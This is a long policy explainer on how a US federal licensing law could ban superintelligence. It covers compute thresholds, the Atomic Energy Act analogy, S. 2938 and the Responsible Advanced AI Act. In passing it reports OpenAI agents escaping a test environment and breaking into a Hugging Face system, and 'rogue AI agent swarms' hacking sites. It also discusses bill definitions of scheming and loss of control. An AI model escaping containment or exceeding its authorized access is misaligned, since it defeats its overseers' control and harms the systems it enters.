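# Designing a federal licensing law that bans superintelligence in the United States

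## How can a licensing law enforce a ban on superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. No developer is publicly known to have built it, and some members of Congress want a federal statute to ensure that nobody in the United States does. The best-known proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal department to oversee advanced AI. A law on this pattern bans superintelligence and requires licenses for powerful AI systems that fall short of it. In practice, enforcement depends mostly on the licenses, because superintelligence does not exist yet and investigators can only look for activity that might produce it.

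### Four kinds of rule

The mildest rule Congress could write is a disclosure duty, which lets developers build what they like as long as they tell the government or the public certain facts about it. Much of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, consists of such duties. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's requirements include incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments.

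A license requirement makes the activity unlawful until the government permits it. The developer must satisfy the agency before starting, and the agency may refuse if the evidence is unclear. Under a disclosure duty, by contrast, the developer can carry on while an official who has read an alarming report looks for a legal power to intervene and then justifies using it.

A development pause is a temporary halt that ends when a stated condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a pause as well as a ban. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version would halt covered development until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing more capable AI systems) until a set of federal guardrails is in place. This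 prohibition would be a pause rather than a ban, however long it lasted, because it would end once the guardrails were in place.

A standing ban has no end date or exit condition. It lasts until Congress repeals it, and the licensing agency cannot grant exceptions.

### Why the ban needs licenses below the line

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialized chips. The model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The result is a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

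The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. As a rule of thumb, the total for the language models now in common use is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The House bill would cover systems starting at 10²⁵ FLOP.

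The length of a training run determines how much time a regulator has to stop it. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, and a hundred thousand would finish it in less than three. A federal investigation that begins with a tip and a subpoena will usually take longer than either. To stop a run that is heading toward superintelligence, officials therefore have to know about it before it starts.

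A bare criminal prohibition would not give them that knowledge. Prosecutors act after an offense, and the ban is premised on the risk that the first offense could do irreparable harm. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a half-finished model was on its way to superintelligence, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and even the developer may not know them in advance. A license requirement would make the case much easier, since the prosecutor would need to prove only that the run was above a certain size and that the developer had no license for it.

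The agency can also attach conditions to the license. A developer might have to describe the planned run, stop at set points so that evaluators can test the unfinished model, keep the weights under guard, and admit inspectors. If the tests reveal an ability that the statute treats as a warning sign, the agency can halt the run while the model is still in one place. Licensed developers would also leave a record of where the large chip clusters are and what they are used for, which would make an undeclared cluster easier to notice.

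All this has to happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a controlled testing environment and gained unauthorized access to a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). A law that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would not have covered those agents while OpenAI was testing them.

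There are serious objections to licensing. It burdens many developers whose systems would never come near superintelligence, and critics warn that slower American development would weaken the country's competitive position. An American license also does not bind laboratories abroad. Giella reports that Bill Gates rejected a mandatory shutdown mechanism and argued for mandatory monitoring instead. Monitoring would give officials much of the early information they need, and a monitoring law with an emergency power attached is fairly close to a licensing law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." But the Secretary would have to find that such a risk exists first, possibly within days and on incomplete evidence, and being unsure would not be enough. Under a license requirement, officials can refuse permission when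 they are uncertain, which seems the better default for a ban on something irreversible.

### The legal tools

Congress seldom writes technical detail into a statute. It sets the duties and limits, then tells an agency to fill in the rest by rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a binding final rule. An AI agency might specify this way which tests a licensed developer must run and how it must protect model weights.

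Agencies also issue orders, which apply the law to a single party. A decision to grant, refuse, suspend or revoke a company's license is an order. Rulemaking commonly takes months or years, but an agency can issue an order much faster. A company that stands to lose a license normally has a right to some kind of hearing, and officials can act before the hearing only if the statute clearly gives them that power.

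If a licensed company skips a required test, the agency might seek a civil penalty, a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. If the company hid the omission from inspectors, the Justice Department might bring criminal charges against it or its executives. Prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, including the mens rea, or state of mind, that the statute requires, such as knowledge or recklessness.

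The company can in turn challenge the agency's decision in court. Judges mainly consider whether Congress gave the agency the power it used, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it had reasonable grounds. They can set aside a rule or order that fails any of these tests. A licensing law therefore has to define the agency's powers precisely, or a company that loses its license will have a good argument that the agency lacked the authority to revoke it.

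### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

The United States already has a statute that forbids one use of a technology and licenses another. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government kept sole control of nuclear weapons and the material for them. Congress created the present structure in 1954, when it rewrote the Act to let private companies build and run reactors.

Section 92 of the Act bans anyone outside the government's program from making, acquiring or possessing an atomic weapon, and private companies cannot apply for an exception. Section 101 bans making, possessing or using a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over civilian licensing in 1975. Other sections require government authorization to hold plutonium or enriched uranium, which the Act calls special nuclear material.

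Licensing nuclear material helps enforce the ban on nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the Commission makes license holders account for what they have, and a diversion should show up in the records before anyone has assembled a weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. The chips are expensive physical objects, and large clusters of them are hard to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity.

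The nuclear comparison stops holding once the training run ends, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. If a thief or a careless employee sends out a copy, revoking the developer's license will not bring it back. A nuclear regulator can confirm that it has recovered all of the stolen material, but an AI regulator could never be sure it had found every copy. An AI statute therefore has to focus more on the period before and during training, and on securing the weights afterwards.

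A licensing law that bans superintelligence lacks a physical test for what it forbids. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. That gap is wide, inspectors can measure it, and an operator will not cross it by accident. Nobody knows of a comparable gap between a very capable AI system and a superintelligent one. Evaluators have to infer a model's abilities from its performance on tests, which may miss some of them, and a finished model can gain abilities later through further training or better software tools. Computing power is also a weaker proxy than uranium, because better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering, and changes far more slowly.

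The Atomic Energy Act also differs in purpose, since it bans private nuclear weapons but leaves the government free to build its own. The drafters of a superintelligence ban must decide whether to include a similar exception. If the worry is that nobody could control such a system, it is hard to see why government ownership would help.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute bans superintelligence or requires a license to train an advanced model. The nearest thing to federal review is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the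 National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their abilities in cyber operations. The order is a limited precedent for a ban because the review happens after a model already exists and is not triggered by the model's general intelligence.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Press accounts, including The Standard's, overstate this when they describe the order as ruling out mandatory licensing before release. Officials cannot base a licensing system on the order, but Congress could create one by statute whatever the order contained. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put that choice to legislators and noted that the voluntary approach could fall short if major developers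 declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too brief to find the risks.

Outsiders have had trouble judging the framework because the administration reportedly declined to publish it after finishing it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it. The administration has shown that it will use compulsion when it has a statute that allows it. In June, according to the same think tank, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access. But export controls govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they are a poor fit for a training run that stays inside an American data center.

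On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) describes a one-page document that calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Trump called it "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that such commitments can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. That might matter in a negligence suit, but it would not stop a company from training a model.

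President Trump's Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence," and for now gives the new term the old statutory meaning. That definition, at *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A statute that banned "super intelligence" without its own definition could therefore be read as banning spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, but it does not require anyone to publish the proposal.

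Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, which changed who will write the bills. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of those voters may have had electricity bills in mind, so the result is not a mandate for a ban on superintelligence. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report of December 4 carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final bill. The leading ideas were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency.

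Trump remains opposed to new regulation. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), and before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. The vote counts support that expectation. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats have.

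The administration may provide one opening for regulation. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to report. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) reports that its charter includes whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. That would be a disclosure duty, the mildest of the four kinds of rule. The bills for a standing ban were still in committee. Unless both chambers pass them before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

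## What have Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed?

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed two plans for federal oversight of advanced AI. In 2023 they released a one-page framework that called for licenses. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would make developers open their most powerful systems to government testing but would not require licenses. Neither plan bans superintelligence, but the bill defines it, and a later ban that copied the bill's wording would have the same drafting problems.

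### The 2023 framework

The senators announced the framework on September 8, 2023, when Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law and Hawley was its senior Republican. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year.

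The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which AGORA reproduces in full, has five parts of one paragraph each. The first, on licensing, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would need working programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to make it harder for the industry to capture its regulator.

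The other four parts cover a lot of ground quickly:

- **Liability:** the oversight body and injured people could both take AI companies to court, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.
- **National security:** export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
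- **Transparency:** developers would disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents.
- **Consumers and children:** people would have a right to human review of adverse decisions made with AI, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The framework is only one page long and does not settle how the licensing would work. It uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, although registration only tells the government that a developer exists, while a regulator can refuse a license. A developer without the required programs would presumably not get a license, but the framework does not say how good those programs must be, or whether the oversight body could refuse a developer that had all of them if its model was too dangerous. It also does not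 say whether a company would need the license before training a model or only before releasing it.

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) supported licensing but insisted that the eventual bill include specific criteria for which systems need a license. The center, an advocacy group, wanted the oversight body to adjust those criteria as training methods improved and to quickly exempt models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also thought that a licensing system still needed to be defined. The idea of licensing did not put off every large company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step."

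### What the 2025 bill requires

On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), with Blumenthal as cosponsor. It applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the starting threshold in the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights would exceed 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens of training data.

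Developers of these systems would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy. They would also have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements.

The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. It applies to the two duties as well as to deployment, so a company that refused to hand over its weights would owe the fine even if it never released the model. The minimum fine might not deter a company with billions in revenue.

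S. 2938 contains no safety criteria and no approval step, although several press accounts make it sound like an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria," and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described Energy Department "testing and approval." The bill's program would "offer" testing and give each developer a formal report on the risks found. A company could learn from the report that its model was likely to escape human control and still release it the next day. The bill is therefore a disclosure law backed by a heavy fine, and it drops the licensing regime the senators proposed in 2023.

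The bill does not define "participate," so a Secretary might try to interpret it as requiring a company to wait until the tests are finished. The department could then delay a release for as long as testing took. But the bill sets no waiting period and gives the department no general power to make rules, so a company that challenged the delay would have a good case.

The bill would require red teams, which test a system by attacking it to find its weaknesses, to have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents," including weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming. The bill defines scheming as behavior intended to deceive a system's designers or operators.

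Some of these definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming," which would literally cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200. Such breadth does little harm in a bill that only gathers data, but a licensing law would need a much narrower definition, because a company might lose its license over such an incident.

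Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. If the program opened at its 90-day deadline, the department would have about nine months of testing to draw on. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also have to suggest any changes to agencies or funding that permanent oversight would need. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, but Congress would not have to act on it.

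The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The section that imposes the duties and fines has no end date or delayed start, so for up to 90 days after enactment, and again after the program ended, developers would be required to participate in a program that did not exist. Courts would probably excuse them, but it would be safer for the statute to do so explicitly.

### Superintelligence and nationalization

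The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. A system must have all of them, or be easy to modify so that it does:

1. It can let a device or program act independently and competently for long periods, in open-ended settings and with broad goals.
2. It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can enable a device or software to potentially modify or enhance its own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control and pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity."

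The second item sets a lower bar than the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, because a system that equals human performance would satisfy it. The third item, however, would exclude a system far more capable than any human if that system had no potential to modify itself. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" also leave a great deal to judgment, so a company facing criminal charges would argue that it had no fair warning of what was illegal.

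S. 2938 avoids that problem because no duty, fine or prohibition depends on whether a system is superintelligent. The definition only determines what the department studies. A company that built a superintelligent system could lawfully release it if the company had participated in the program and supplied what the Secretary requested.

The bill requires the department to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. The department would also develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including potential nationalization, meaning government ownership. It could propose nationalization, but the bill gives it no power to carry out the proposal. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) wrongly claims that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology"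 if it found adverse events probable enough.

### Internal use

The bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer," for example by selling it or publishing its weights. A company could therefore run a covered model on its own servers for years without deploying it. This is a serious gap in a law concerned with superintelligence, because a developer might use its best model to design a better one before selling either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's system in July 2026 would not have counted as deployed under this definition.

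The duties to participate and to hand over materials also apply to developers who have deployed nothing, so the Secretary could ask for the weights of an internal model. But the Secretary would first have to know the model existed, and the bill does not require anyone to report a new model or a planned training run. A company might also argue that it falls outside the definition of a covered developer because a purely internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce."

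The bill is also unclear about when the duties begin. A covered developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run," which suggests the duties apply from the outset. But the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company halfway through its first run of that size could argue it had no such system yet. Drafters could fix most of these problems by requiring notice of any planned run above the threshold and counting internal use as deployment.

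### A threshold that only Congress can change

The 10²⁶ figure would be hard to change because the Secretary can do little more than propose a new definition of covered systems by rule. The new definition takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, and S. 2938 provides no faster procedure for this one.

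If developers found a way to reach the same level of ability with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵. The law would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous. The Secretary also could not exempt a large model that was plainly harmless. The Center for AI Policy had asked for a law that could cover the first kind of model and exempt the second. The senators evidently saw the first problem, since the department's plan must account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency," but the plan cannot change the threshold either.

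The senators' choice is defensible because it prevents an agency from extending fines of $1 million a day to small developers without a vote in Congress, and it gives companies a threshold they can plan around. As a compromise, the new definition could take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passed a resolution against it. If Congress did nothing, the threshold would still keep up with the technology.

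### Supporters and critics

Groups worried about advanced AI mostly welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, was also enthusiastic about the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, praises it for giving the government essentially all the information about the most advanced systems before deployment. The post's author took the reference to nationalization as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence.

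The post makes two main criticisms of the bill. First, the bill covers only developers in the United States, although superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The post recommends that the department's plan explain how the government could be assured that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, most likely through verifiable agreements. This would be easy to add, since it only lengthens a report. Second, developers need not disclose anything before training begins or before they use a system internally. The Secretary's power to request materials partly addresses this, but it is a poor substitute for automatic notice. The post accepts that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence.

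Free-market critics object that the bill would discourage innovation. The magazine Reason argues that fewer people will want to advance the technology if the government can take any company whose product is too good. The bill gives the government no such right, so this objection holds only to the extent that official talk of nationalization might frighten some investors. Reason also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, as the kind of benefit that regulation puts at risk. But it does so in criticizing a different Hawley bill, on liability, and AlphaFold's training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

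When the senators introduced the bill, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* noted the White House's warnings that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. S. 2938 would be a fairly light burden, since it affects few companies and does not make them wait for approval. Security seems a better reason for concern, because the Energy Department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on how the department must store the weights or who may see them.

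### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and attracted little support there. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

The senators tried again after the agent attacks of summer 2026. Solender (2026) reported on September 15, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that they had written to congressional leaders to press for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, citing the "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and systems. Hawley made a milder case to reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

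Republican leaders were not persuaded. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a different AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect AI legislation to reach a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium, which S. 2938 does not contain, would make the country lose its edge over China. He had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

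The Senate's faster route, unanimous consent, was no easier, because a single objection blocks a bill. On September 16, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to a bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would require an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced AI. Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. His objection applies less to S. 2938, whose main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, but that bill would still have needed every senator's consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that objections from both parties stopped various other bills in the last week before the campaign break.

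Hawley and Blumenthal did not get their vote before the election. On September 29, exactly a year after the bill was introduced, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Commerce Committee would take no action on AI safety before the election. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said any committee vote on the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar would have to wait until the post-election session. By then, Hawley was promoting a separate bill on liability for AI agents, and MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told a hearing he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

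## What does the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contain?

Seven months after Hawley and Blumenthal released their one-page framework, the Center for AI Policy published a far more detailed licensing plan, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Act would require permits (its word for licenses) for the most capable general-purpose systems, track the chips used to train them, and make developers pay for the harm they cause. It creates a top tier of systems that might never qualify for release, though it does not ban superintelligence by name.

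The Act is model legislation, a draft that members of Congress can copy or adapt. It had no congressional sponsor when the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced it on April 9. A LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a news report to that effect. Some web pages get this wrong. *The Dawn of Regulation*, for instance, presents the Act as a Senate bill led by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters. The Center had posted the text a month before the announcement, in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), and linked it to part of an action plan that the company Gladstone AI had written for the State Department.

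### Four tiers of concern

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB* (2024), a blogger's clause-by-clause reading that quotes many of the provisions, sets out the boundaries and duties as follows:

| Tier | Boundary | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low-concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Initially, any system whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
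| 2. Medium-concern | A small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks. Initially, 10²⁴ FLOP or more, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan in advance, test monthly, and stop at 80 percent on any listed benchmark |
| 3. High-concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
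| 4. Extremely high-concern | The agency must write a definition within 12 months of enactment | The agency must write deployment requirements within 30 months |

10²⁴ FLOP is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It is one hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938, the senators' 2025 bill. A model with 70 billion weights would reach it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should have been higher, but crossing it puts a fairly small burden on a developer, since a medium-concern system needs no permit.

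A system moves to the third tier through a capability trigger, a duty that applies because of what the system can do, whatever its size. A medium-concern developer must stop training and report to the agency once its model scores 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks. This is a sensible combination because size is easy to measure and determines which developers have to run the tests, whose results then determine who needs a permit.

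A weakness of the Act is that it initially classifies a system below 10²⁴ FLOP as low-concern, even if the system would pass every benchmark, and doesn't require the developer to test it.

Unlike the Secretary of Energy under S. 2938, the new agency could correct this without going back to Congress. It would have to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz objects that the review works in only one direction, and wants the agency to ask also whether each threshold is still necessary. Otherwise, systems that turned out to be harmless might need permits indefinitely.

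### Exemptions and the fast track

Existing systems would benefit from a grandfather clause. Developers of narrow tools could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The Act's examples of such tools include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators.

Mowshowitz doubts that a tool's purpose is the right test. A company might adapt a powerful general model to recommend films, but the model would still have its other capabilities. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, saw a similar gap for models built for a narrow purpose from the start. A system built to predict supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast world events, and would then contain extensive knowledge of subjects other than prices. The agency could address both cases by asking fast-track applicants for test results as well as a product description, though this would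 make the form longer.

### From buying chips to a training permit

The Act would create a registry of high-performance AI hardware and require anyone who wanted to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" a covered chip to file a form. Filing would be the first duty of a startup that bought 10,000 advanced chips for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, points out in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that moving even one chip without the form would be a crime.

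The registry tracks chips roughly as nuclear licensing tracks plutonium. If the startup bought 10,000 chips but its data center held only 6,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 4,000. The registry would be less useful against a developer who trained a model on ordinary computers in many places, which Robins considered a serious gap. Mowshowitz expected that, for some time, this method would remain too inefficient for training dangerous models.

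Next, the startup registers a training plan that states who will train the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum amount of computation they will use. The plan must also include the model's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz notes that this is odd because nobody can know the scores before training. Presumably the startup would give a forecast.

Training can then begin. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run would take about 58 days. Suppose the startup tests the model after 30 days, when it is about half trained, and it scores 82 percent on one of the benchmarks. The startup must then stop training and report the result. The model is now a high-concern system, and the startup needs permits to continue.

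The startup needs a hardware permit for this set of chips, and would have to apply again to add substantially to the cluster. The agency would look at the startup's cybersecurity, its protection against physical theft, and how well it checks the identity of anyone who rents the machines. A separate permit covers possession of the model's weights.

The training permit has the most demanding application. The startup would have to state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why these are safe, and give a theory that predicts how they will develop. It would also need a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, such as halting the run and informing the government. The agency would consider the startup's compute budget and schedule, its defenses against intruders, and its safeguards against the model escaping during training. The permit would cover only the features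 described in the application. A panel would aim to decide within 60 days, and training after a refusal would be a felony.

Monthly tests are too infrequent for large clusters. With 100,000 chips, the startup would finish the run in under six days, before the first test was due. A developer that expected to reach the frontier would need a permit from the outset, but a developer that misjudged its model, or claimed to, could finish training a high-concern system without a permit. Tests at fixed amounts of computation, such as each time the total doubled, would work at any training speed.

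### Liability and insurance

Developers with a permit could still be sued. The Act gives developers a duty of care and allows private parties and public authorities to sue. It also imposes strict liability, with an exception for bona fide errors, so a developer would have to pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. Liability is joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Courts could add punitive damages.

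The Act rules out two defenses developers would probably try. A company could not escape liability by arguing that it had published the model openly, or that nobody could have foreseen that the system would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developer did not intend. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle but suspects this version goes too far.

The agency could also make liability insurance a condition of a permit, and it would consider an applicant's plan for obtaining insurance when deciding whether to grant one. A startup with few assets has little to lose from a large judgment, but an insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to examine the model first and might refuse to cover it. Liability can make developers more careful about ordinary harms, but it adds little to a ban on superintelligence, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed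 millions of people, and there might be no court left to award damages.

### Could a developer ever get permission for the top tier?

The Act leaves the agency to decide what an extremely high-concern system is. In setting the requirements for such systems, the agency would take into account:

- whether the architecture is fundamentally safe;
- whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned;
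- whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction;
- whether it is inherently unable to replicate autonomously; and
- whether it is inherently unable to accelerate science or engineering enough to pose national security risks.

Mowshowitz answers no to all five for any system that deserved the label. He allows that a new architecture or method of proof might one day change the first two answers, but he thinks that until then the tier amounts to a formal way of forbidding such systems.

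The fifth item is hard to reconcile with superintelligence. A system that exceeded humans in most domains would presumably exceed them in science and engineering, so it could almost certainly speed up work in those fields. If the Act required this showing, a superintelligent system could not pass unless the agency decided that faster research posed no risk to national security.

But the Act only requires the agency to consider the five items. The agency could decide that strong evidence on alignment made up for a failure on another item, or define the tier so narrowly that no system ever fell into it. A standing ban would leave the agency no such discretion. The top tier is closer to a development pause of unknown length, since it could end once a developer showed whatever the agency had decided to require.

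Another problem is that the deployment requirements might not exist until two and a half years after enactment. Until then, a company with an extremely capable system would presumably face only the rules for high-concern systems.

Requirements for deployment also do not stop anyone from building the system. Under the Act, a developer would still need a training permit, which S. 2938 does not require. The agency could refuse the permit, but the Act does not require it to. To turn the fourth tier into a standing ban, Congress would have to define it in the statute, apply it to training, and remove the agency's power to approve anything in it.

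ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, included a more direct ban in its own licensing proposal. The proposed regulator could enforce a rule that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, even against models too small to need a license. Someone would still have to decide how to measure "general tasks."

### The argument over the Act

In his article, Chilson called the Act "shocking in its authoritarianism." He argued that it covered systems from weather forecasting to weapons, let officials attach arbitrary conditions to permits, and allowed them to halt research if a model proved too competent. He also objected that the agency would fund itself through fees and fines, giving it a reason to impose more of them and less need to answer to Congress.

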